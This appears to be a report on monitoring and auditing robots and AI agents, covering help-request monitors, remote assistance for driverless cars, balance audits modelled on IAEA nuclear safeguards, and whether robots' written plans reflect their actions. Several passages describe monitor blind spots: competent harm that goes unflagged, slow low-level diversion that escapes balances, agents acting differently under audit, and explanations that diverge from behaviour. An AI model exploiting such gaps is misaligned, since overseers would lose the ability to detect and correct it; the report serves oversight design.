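Both checks were necessary. In 10 runs, Tang and Zhi moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail. The full system called the operator and returned control correctly every time. Without the image check, it missed all 10 failures, because the robot moved normally towards the place where the box had been. Without the action check, it caught 9 of the 10 but was much less reliable at returning control. Two earlier methods, LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger, caught 4 and 8 of the failures respectively and made needless calls in 8 or 9 of the 10 undisturbed runs. However, Tang and Zhi had adapted both methods to a setting they were not designed for.

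AutoIntervene's main purpose is to collect corrections for training. On seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box, the model initially succeeded in 30.9 per cent of unassisted runs. After two rounds of corrections and retraining, it succeeded in 80.0 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent when the operator decided when to take over. Ten extra full demonstrations per task raised success only to 56.0 per cent. On two longer tasks, three rounds raised success from 28 to 88 per cent in one and from 8 to 48 per cent in the other.

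With AutoIntervene, the operator was in control for an average of 122.9 seconds per task, about a third less than the 179.9 seconds with manual switching. These figures count only time in control. Manual switching also requires someone to watch every run in full, so AutoIntervene could save much more time than this, or none if the operator has to wait at the controls in case they are needed. The success rates describe the retrained model working alone, so they don't measure how well a person recognises a problem.

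### Setting and sharing a budget for human help

AutoIntervene does not limit how often it calls for help. An older line of research started with how much time the person could give. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the operator set a budget for the share of time steps at which the robot may call for help, such as 1 per cent. The robot calls if the novelty or risk of its situation exceeds a threshold. It measures novelty by how much several copies of its model, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task. With a budget of 1 per cent, each threshold is the level that only 1 per cent of earlier situations exceeded.

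In a simulated task of fitting a ring over a peg, the novelty test triggered calls at 1.15 per cent of steps and the risk test at 0.79 per cent. Each rate is close to the operator's budget, but together they come to 1.94 per cent, nearly twice the budget. An operator who adds a second test should therefore divide the budget between the two.

The number of calls matters because each one interrupts the person. The paper defines the burden as:

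burden = number of calls × (time lost in switching + human actions per call)

Once trained, ThriftyDAgger made 1.35 calls per run and needed 21.3 human actions, while an earlier method, SafeDAgger, made 4 calls and needed 19.5 actions. If switching takes no time, SafeDAgger requires slightly less human work. If each switch takes as long as ten actions (an invented figure), the total work is equivalent to about 35 actions for ThriftyDAgger and 60 for SafeDAgger.

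Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session. They completed 5.1 when participants had no game to play but had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. The study was small, but it supports having software call people instead of asking them to watch.

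With a larger fleet, several robots may need help at once. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, give every robot a priority score and send each free person to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. Each intervention has a minimum length so that people don't jump between robots. In the version they recommend, robots that are stuck come first, then those whose models are uncertain, then those likely to get stuck soon. They judge the allocation by its return on human effort:

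return = (people ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)

In simulations with 100 robots, the new rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods tested. However, the reward counts progress on the task. If a robot damages something without getting stuck or losing reward, neither the priority score nor the return will reflect the damage.

More recent monitors tend to fix the rate of false alarms instead of the amount of human help. Park and colleagues let the operator choose the largest acceptable share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, and tested values from 15 to 25 per cent. Even at the lowest setting, a fleet with 1,000 successful runs a day could produce 150 needless calls, or two and a half hours of work at a minute each. The limit holds only while new runs resemble those used to set it. Neither this method nor ThriftyDAgger's budget guarantees that the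 monitor catches any particular share of failures, but the budget keeps the workload roughly fixed, while under a fixed false-alarm rate it grows with the number of runs.

Other recent systems reduce the need for people. When Zhou and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm, the arm holds still while software checks whether the robot can clear the obstacle itself and then whether another robot can reach it. The software calls a person only if both checks fail. Song and colleagues' system never calls a person. It adds a sentence to the original instruction, such as a direction to grasp again, and the same model tries once more. This raised success on a standard benchmark from 70.9 to 80.2 per cent. These repairs save a lot of human time, but they also hide incidents from reviewers. The operator should log the repairs and send reviewers a random sample, because frequent recoveries, such as from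 fifty bad grasps a day, may be a sign that the robot is about to break something.

### Driverless cars and the request for help

Driverless cars use a similar arrangement on public roads. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque et al., 2022), a paper on fleets, lists Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose vehicles query remote staff when they are at risk or cannot make progress. The unit of review is the request for help. This is convenient because each request comes with a scene and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, which a person can answer without judging steering movements.

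The faster a vehicle moves, the fewer decisions a person can make for it in time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so if an answer takes that long, the car has to avoid collisions by itself. Remote staff can help with decisions that can wait, such as whether to drive around a parked lorry, provided that the car can slow down or stop safely in the meantime. The car is also safer if it keeps checking for obstacles after it gets an answer, because the person may have relied on an outdated image.

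The number of staff per vehicle depends on waiting time as well as workload. Suppose 100 cars each request help once every two hours and an answer takes a minute on average. That is 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person could just about do. But if requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, each car waits in that person's queue for five minutes on average. Two people reduce the wait to 13 seconds, and three to less than 2 seconds.

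These averages don't hold when many cars have the same problem at the same time. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 30 of the cars request help at once, three people need ten minutes to answer them all, and the waiting cars may block the road. An operator should plan for the largest group of cars that one event could affect, and decide in advance what a car does if nobody answers.

Adding staff doesn't help when a car's software fails to recognise that it can't handle a situation. If the software recognises 95 per cent of such situations, the other 5 per cent never reach a person. A fall in requests for help is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in flags. Random reviews help here too, if they cover stretches of driving in which the car made no request. The operator can also check whether collisions and hard braking were preceded by a request.

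The options in a request also influence the answer. If the car offers a choice between two lanes, the person may pick the better one and not notice that the whole road is closed. Staff need a way to reject all the options, and some test cases should show only wrong ones.

### When success itself is harmful

All these monitors detect either failure at the task or departure from successful runs, so they may miss a robot that does something harmful competently. Suppose a robot that fills pill boxes puts one patient's tablets in another patient's box, but grips them firmly, moves smoothly and finishes on time. The progress probe would probably report normal progress, and AutoIntervene would find many similar moments in its memory. Park and colleagues' detector learned from runs labelled by whether the task succeeded, so it has no basis for flagging the error unless someone has labelled such a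 run as a failure.

The reverse mistake is also possible. If a robot stops because a child has reached into the box, its progress falls behind and the probe raises an alarm. The alarm is useful if it goes to a person, but a system that responds to every stall by prompting the model to try again could make the situation worse.

It is also unclear how well the monitors would work on an untrustworthy model. The failures in these experiments were accidental, with causes such as displaced objects and bad grasps. A good score on them is evidence that a monitor can catch accidents, but little evidence that it would detect a model pursuing a different goal. Operators could learn more by recording runs in which a robot skilfully does something it should not, using the same objects and movements as in ordinary work, and counting how often the monitors raise an alarm.

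People can catch some of this harm if they review the robot's effects on objects instead of its movements. Software could save an image each time a gripper closes on something and each time it lets go, and show both to a reviewer next to the instruction. The reviewer could then see the wrong name on the pill box, which data on joint angles would not show. A robot that moves 50 objects an hour would produce 100 images. At five seconds each, checking them all would take just over eight minutes, so one reviewer could cover about seven robots. Checking a random sample would let the reviewer cover far more.

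## Auditing systems whose actions and plans cannot be read

An image of a gripper closing on a pill box shows a reviewer what a robot has just done, but not what it will do next. To know that, the reviewer needs to see the robot's plan, and some robots have no plan that a person could read. Whether they do depends on what the planning part of the software passes to the part that moves the motors.

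### Words or numbers between planner and controller

Large models are good at understanding scenes and instructions, but too slow to steer an arm many times a second. *Fast-in-Slow*, a paper on robot manipulation, gives this as the reason many robots combine a slow planner with a fast controller.

Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write out its plan before it moves. According to its technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model breaks a task, such as sorting clothes, into short written steps like "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes", then turns each step into motor commands. A person can compare the step with the instruction and, if the software waits, object before the arm moves.

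Helix, which controls a humanoid robot, passes numbers instead. Figure AI's *Helix* describes a planner with 7 billion parameters that processes the camera images and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses everything relevant to the task into one latent vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the model develops during training. A much smaller controller combines the latest vector with its own view of the scene and issues 200 commands a second, or 22 to 29 per vector. Figure trained the two parts together, so the controller's errors shaped what the planner puts into the vector, but nothing in that process gives any number a meaning that a person could look up. An hour of work produces between 25,000 and 32,000 vectors, and someone who read them all would still not know which cupboard the robot was heading for. The newer Helix 02 also passes latent goals to its faster layers, according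 to Bit Rebels' *Helix 02*.

Helix has one readable output besides its movements: an estimate of the percentage of the task completed, which determines when it stops. The estimate is worth logging, but it is not an independent check because it comes from the same network that moves the arm.

Other researchers are replacing plans written in words with latent ones. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several papers from the same year on latent planning for robots. One of them, Fast-ThinkAct, aims to produce latent plans that software can still translate into words.

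A computer-use model that sends fine mouse movements, say 50 a second, looks just as unreadable from the inside. But the computer provides a readable unit of action, which the kitchen doesn't. When the mouse button goes down, the operating system can usually identify what is under the pointer, and software can record "clicked Confirm payment, £40" however the pointer got there. This fails in a remote desktop window, where the local machine has only a picture, so the software has to record the click on the remote machine. It also fails in a drawing program, where no stroke means much until the picture is finished.

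### Checking effects, results and predictions

A reviewer who cannot read an agent's steps can still compare the state of the world before and after it acts. In a kitchen, that means recording where the objects are and which doors and taps are open. On a computer, it means listing the files, database entries and permissions that have changed. If software makes the comparison once a minute, a change can go unnoticed for a minute, plus the time a person needs to review it. The comparison misses actions that leave no trace in the recorded state, such as a robot swinging a knife past someone's face on the way to the drawer, or an agent reading a confidential file. It also doesn't show who made a change, such as moving the kettle in a shared kitchen.

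Checking the outcome against a specification takes less work, because the operator checks only the listed properties, such as the width of a machined part, whether a program passes its tests, or the contents of a parcel. However, this reveals a mistake only when the work is finished, which may be hours later. It also misses whatever the specification leaves out. A parcel can be correct even though the robot cracked a shelf while packing it. Adding "nothing else has changed" to the specification would catch the cracked shelf, but then the operator would have to measure the whole room again.

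Both checks examine what has already happened, whereas prediction can give a warning before anything moves. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictive check for a robot model that writes its plan in words. After each written step, the system draws several candidate command sequences from the model and simulates the result of each. A separate vision-language model scores how well each result matches the step, and the robot carries out the sequence with the best match. If the step is to pick up the soup and one candidate would grasp the cream cheese, the system can choose another.

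Wu and colleagues report that the check raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks and by up to 20 per cent with new instructions, objects or backgrounds. In their simulated tests, copies of the simulator made the predictions. A real kitchen cannot be copied this way, so a real robot would need a learned model of what happens when it pushes, pours or drops something. Such a model is probably least reliable in unusual situations, where a warning matters most. The check also takes time, and choosing the best of several candidates does not help if all of them are bad, so a safety system would need to stop the robot when no candidate reaches a minimum score. Helix has no written steps to compare a prediction with, but software could use the user's instruction instead, although it is less specific.

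The remaining option is to decode a property from the model's activations, as the progress probe does for the share of a task remaining. Helix's latent vector is a natural place to try this, because the planner's influence on the controller passes through it. An engineer could record thousands of vectors along with the object the robot then picked up, and train a probe to predict the object from the vector. The probe would produce its prediction within milliseconds, but it would predict only the property it was trained on, such as the target object, and not how hard the robot will squeeze it. The controller also has its own camera images and may not do what the vector suggests. The engineer would also have to test the probe again whenever the developer retrains the model, because the same numbers may then represent something else.

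### How nuclear inspectors audit a plant by its balance

A balance audit adds up what went in and what came out over a period and compares the difference with what is still there. Nuclear inspectors have relied on this for decades. The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and its glossary of safeguards terms sets out the method. For one area of a plant and one period:

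material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 203 kg, then 7 kg is unaccounted for. An auditor can work this out without watching or understanding any individual operation.

Whether 7 kg is alarming depends partly on how much would be dangerous. The IAEA sets the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The time allowed for detection depends on how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components, which is estimated at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. An operator of AI agents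 could similarly set the interval between audits according to how soon a loss would become irreversible.

The 7 kg gap also has to be compared with the measurement error. In plants that handle liquids and powders, the balance almost never comes to exactly zero. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 per cent for a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. If the 1 per cent applies to the 800 kg received, the standard error is 8 kg, so a 7 kg gap is weak evidence that material is missing.

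With the same percentage error, more material can go missing undetected from a larger plant. Suppose inspectors investigate whenever the balance shows a loss of more than two standard errors, which happens by chance in 2.3 per cent of periods. The throughputs in the table are invented, and the other figures follow from the 1 per cent error, assuming a normal distribution.

| Plutonium processed in the period | Standard error | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing | Loss that would raise an alarm 95% of the time |
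|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | Over 99.9% | 3.6 kg |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 50% | 15 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 16% | 29 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 2.9% | 292 kg |

In the largest plant, the theft of a significant quantity barely changes the chance of an alarm. Raising the alarm limit to three standard errors would reduce false alarms to about one period in 740, but would make detection in the 800 kg plant as unlikely as a false alarm is now.

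### Why slow removal is harder to find

Closing the balance more often makes sudden removal much easier to detect. If the 800 kg plant closes its balance every month, it processes about 67 kg in each period, with a standard error of 0.67 kg (ignoring the error in measuring the stock). A thief who takes 8 kg in one month leaves a gap of 12 standard errors. But if the thief spreads the same amount over a year, at 22 grams a day, the gap is only one standard error each month.

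Whether the monthly balances together give good evidence depends on the kind of measurement error. Random errors partly cancel, so if each month's error is independent, the year's total has a standard error of 2.3 kg and the missing 8 kg raises an alarm 93 per cent of the time. CUSUM gains the same advantage by adding up weak scores. A systematic error, such as a scale that always reads 1 per cent high, doesn't cancel, because it has the same direction every month. If all the error is systematic, the monthly balances have a 16 per cent chance of detecting the slow theft, no better than one yearly balance. Real plants have both kinds of error, so recalibrating the instruments may do more against slow removal than auditing more often.

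The balance is also only as good as the plant's records, so inspectors measure a sample of the stored items themselves. The IAEA calculates the sample size as:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable probability of missing the loss, and D is the number of items that must be short for the total to reach the significant quantity. In a store with 1,000 containers of 2 kg each, a thief can take that quantity by emptying 4 containers. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, inspectors must check 528 containers, but the checks can be rough because an empty container is obvious. If the thief instead takes 1 per cent from each of 400 containers, a sample of 8 is enough to include one, but the inspectors' instruments must detect 20 g missing from 2 kg. Auditors therefore need many rough checks to catch concentrated harm, but can catch thinly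 spread harm with a few precise ones.

### Balances for the work of agents

Many agents handle something whose inflows and outflows can be checked against each other, such as money, warehouse stock or computing time. A trading firm's position is its purchases minus its sales, so limits on it can work without anyone reading the orders. Items that can be counted individually are the easiest to check. Where material consists of identifiable items, the IAEA expects a balance of exactly zero and treats any difference as a problem to investigate. A robot that packs sealed boxes should meet that standard, but one that pours coffee beans can't, because a few grams will always be unaccounted for.

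Tracking computing time is more like tracking plutonium in a large plant. If a company's records of chip use have a standard error of 1 per cent, an unauthorised job on 10 of 1,000 chips is as hard to detect from the total as one on 1,000 of 100,000 chips.

Dividing the balance into smaller areas helps with the problem of size and can also reveal mistakes that don't change the total. If a robot puts one patient's tablets in another patient's box, the pharmacy's total still comes to zero because no tablet has left the building. A separate balance for each box would show the error. Smaller areas require more measurements, and the IAEA likewise relates the size of an area to how accurately plants can measure what crosses its boundary.

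A stock balance cannot reveal the theft of information, because someone who copies a file leaves the original in place. To detect the theft, an operator has to watch what leaves the network instead.

### Estimating behaviour from a few trial runs

These checks all apply to work that an agent is doing or has done, but an auditor can also test the agent before it starts. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to do this with few trial runs. The method, CAD, needs a record of situations, actions and scores, along with the agent's probability of taking each action in each situation, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the individual actions.

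The auditor starts with logs from another source, such as an older version of the agent or a human driver. The new agent may often enter situations that are rare in those logs. Li and colleagues call these situations audit blind spots. Reweighting the old data can correct for some of the difference. If a situation comes up ten times as often for the new agent as it does in the logs, each logged example of it counts ten times. But if the logs contain only one such example, the estimate depends on a single event, and if they contain none, reweighting cannot help.

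CAD chooses trial runs that make the combined data resemble the new agent's behaviour. For each pair of a situation and an action, let d be the share of time that the new agent would spend there and q its share in the combined data. The method minimises:

mismatch = sum of d² / q over all pairs

The minimum mismatch is 1, when the two distributions are identical. In an invented example with only two situations, A and B, the new agent would spend half its time in each, but 99 of 100 logged runs are in A. The mismatch is 25.3. If the auditor adds 20 runs of the new agent operating normally, ten fall in each situation and the mismatch drops to 3.0. If the auditor instead runs all 20 in B, it drops to 1.7, because no runs are wasted on A, which the logs already cover.

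A trial can't start just anywhere. A car has to drive to the junction before anyone can see how it turns, so CAD chooses only among patterns of visits that the environment allows. It also has to estimate the environment's rules from the data. It runs some of the trials, updates the estimate and chooses again, usually in three rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a wall, on a simulated lunar lander, and on a driving agent in a simulator, using scenes of about nine seconds recorded on real roads. The driving score penalised leaving the road or hitting something. The table gives the typical error of the estimated average score, taking square roots where the paper gives squared errors.

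| Test | Logged runs | Trial runs | Logs alone | With partly or fully random trials | With runs of the agent itself | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (true score 3.0) | 100 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Lander (true score about 14) | 1,000 | 10 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Lander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
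| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Choosing trials carefully helps most when there are few of them. On the grid, five well-chosen runs gave a useful estimate, while the logs alone did not. With 200 driving trials, CAD was hardly better than simply running the agent, and with 500 logged runs it did slightly worse, though that difference is within the margin of error. On the lander, the typical error was still large, at 4.9 on a true score of 14.

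All of these figures concern the average score, which can be excellent even if the agent occasionally causes a disaster. If a crash lowered the score of a driving run by 1 point, one crash in every 100 runs would change the average by only 0.01, less than the smallest typical error in the driving tests. The choice of trials makes this problem worse, because the mismatch formula includes how often the agent enters a situation but not how much damage it could do there. A situation that the agent rarely enters therefore gets few trials, even if it is deadly. Li and colleagues leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work. Until that is done, an auditor worried about rare harm should reserve some trials for the most dangerous situations, however unlikely they are. The method also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it does in the audit, which an untrustworthy agent might not.

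### Requiring robots to write down their steps

Since these substitutes all miss something, a regulator or customer might require the planner to pass written steps to the controller. Reviewers could then use most of the methods that work for coding agents, such as comparing a step with the instruction, searching a month of steps for a forbidden object, or approving a step before the robot carries it out.

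Requiring written plans might even improve performance. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the model makes more progress on multi-stage tasks when it writes its steps first, because turning "sort the clothes" into short steps and then into movements is easier than doing both at once. However, Google only compared the model with and without written steps, not with a model that plans in vectors.

The most obvious drawback of passing words is that it is slower. If a step has 30 tokens and the planner writes 100 tokens a second (both invented figures), each step takes 0.3 seconds to write, while Helix's planner updates its vector every 0.11 to 0.14 seconds. The delay hardly matters for sorting laundry, but it might for catching a falling glass. Words are also imprecise. "Tilt the cup a little" leaves out the angle, which a vector can include. Figure AI has not published a comparison between Helix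 and a version that passes words, so the size of the loss is unknown.

A more serious objection is that the written step may not describe what the controller does. The controller may try to follow the step and fail, as when a robot whose plan names the soup picks up the cream cheese. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the written plans were all correct on a set of familiar tasks, and most failures came from the movements. Checking the result catches this kind of error. The model may also choose its movements for other reasons and write a plausible step alongside them. The result may then match the text in every ordinary case and differ only in the unusual one that a reviewer cares about.

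Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reaches its decision. On 200 scenes, they compared versions of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each written explanation fitted the scene. The later version often predicted a path closer to the human driver's even where its explanation was no better, and sometimes where it was worse. Its driving had evidently improved through something other than the written explanations.

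They then trained a model to keep its description of the scene, its reason, its decision and its path consistent with one another. In scenes with artificially added or removed hazards, it responded 1.6 times as well as an existing model. For example, a car whose stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree should stay in its lane once the tree is removed. But Foutter and colleagues stress that this consistency does not prove that the text caused the movement, since a model can compute the path separately and still write a matching explanation.

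Replacing the text while the robot works is a more direct test. Two experiments did this with the same model, DeepThinkVLA, and came to different conclusions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object but inserted the reasoning the model writes for the correct instruction. The correct text repaired the robot's behaviour, and wrong text corrupted it, mainly in tasks where only language determines the goal. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reversed one kind of claim at a time, such as which object the robot was holding, and left the rest unchanged. The actions changed, but not reliably in the direction the new text implied. Deleting the text altered the action in 18.6 per cent of cases, and replacing it with gibberish did so in 22.2 per cent, so part of the text's influence may be mere disturbance.

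The results are compatible if the model uses text to settle what it cannot see. When a table holds a bowl and a bottle and either could be the target, the model would use the text to choose. When the camera shows an empty gripper, a sentence saying that it holds the bowl would have less influence, because it conflicts with the image and with the unchanged sentences around it. A reviewer could then trust the written steps more about which object the robot is going for than about how it will handle that object. Both experiments tested one model in simulation, so other robots may differ.

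A rule requiring written steps should therefore also cover the controller's other inputs. If the planner passes a vector along with a sentence, the vector can carry a different plan, so the rule would have to exclude the vector or limit what it can contain. The rule can't exclude the controller's camera, which the robot needs to grasp anything, so some influence on the controller will always bypass the text.

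An operator can measure how closely the robot follows its written steps by editing them in trial runs, such as changing "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", and counting how often the robot follows the edit. If it does so in 95 of 100 trials, the true rate is probably between 89 and 98 per cent, and approving a step gives a reviewer real control over the robot's target. If it does so in only 50, the text is a poor basis for approval, and reviewers should rely on the images of what the gripper picks up.
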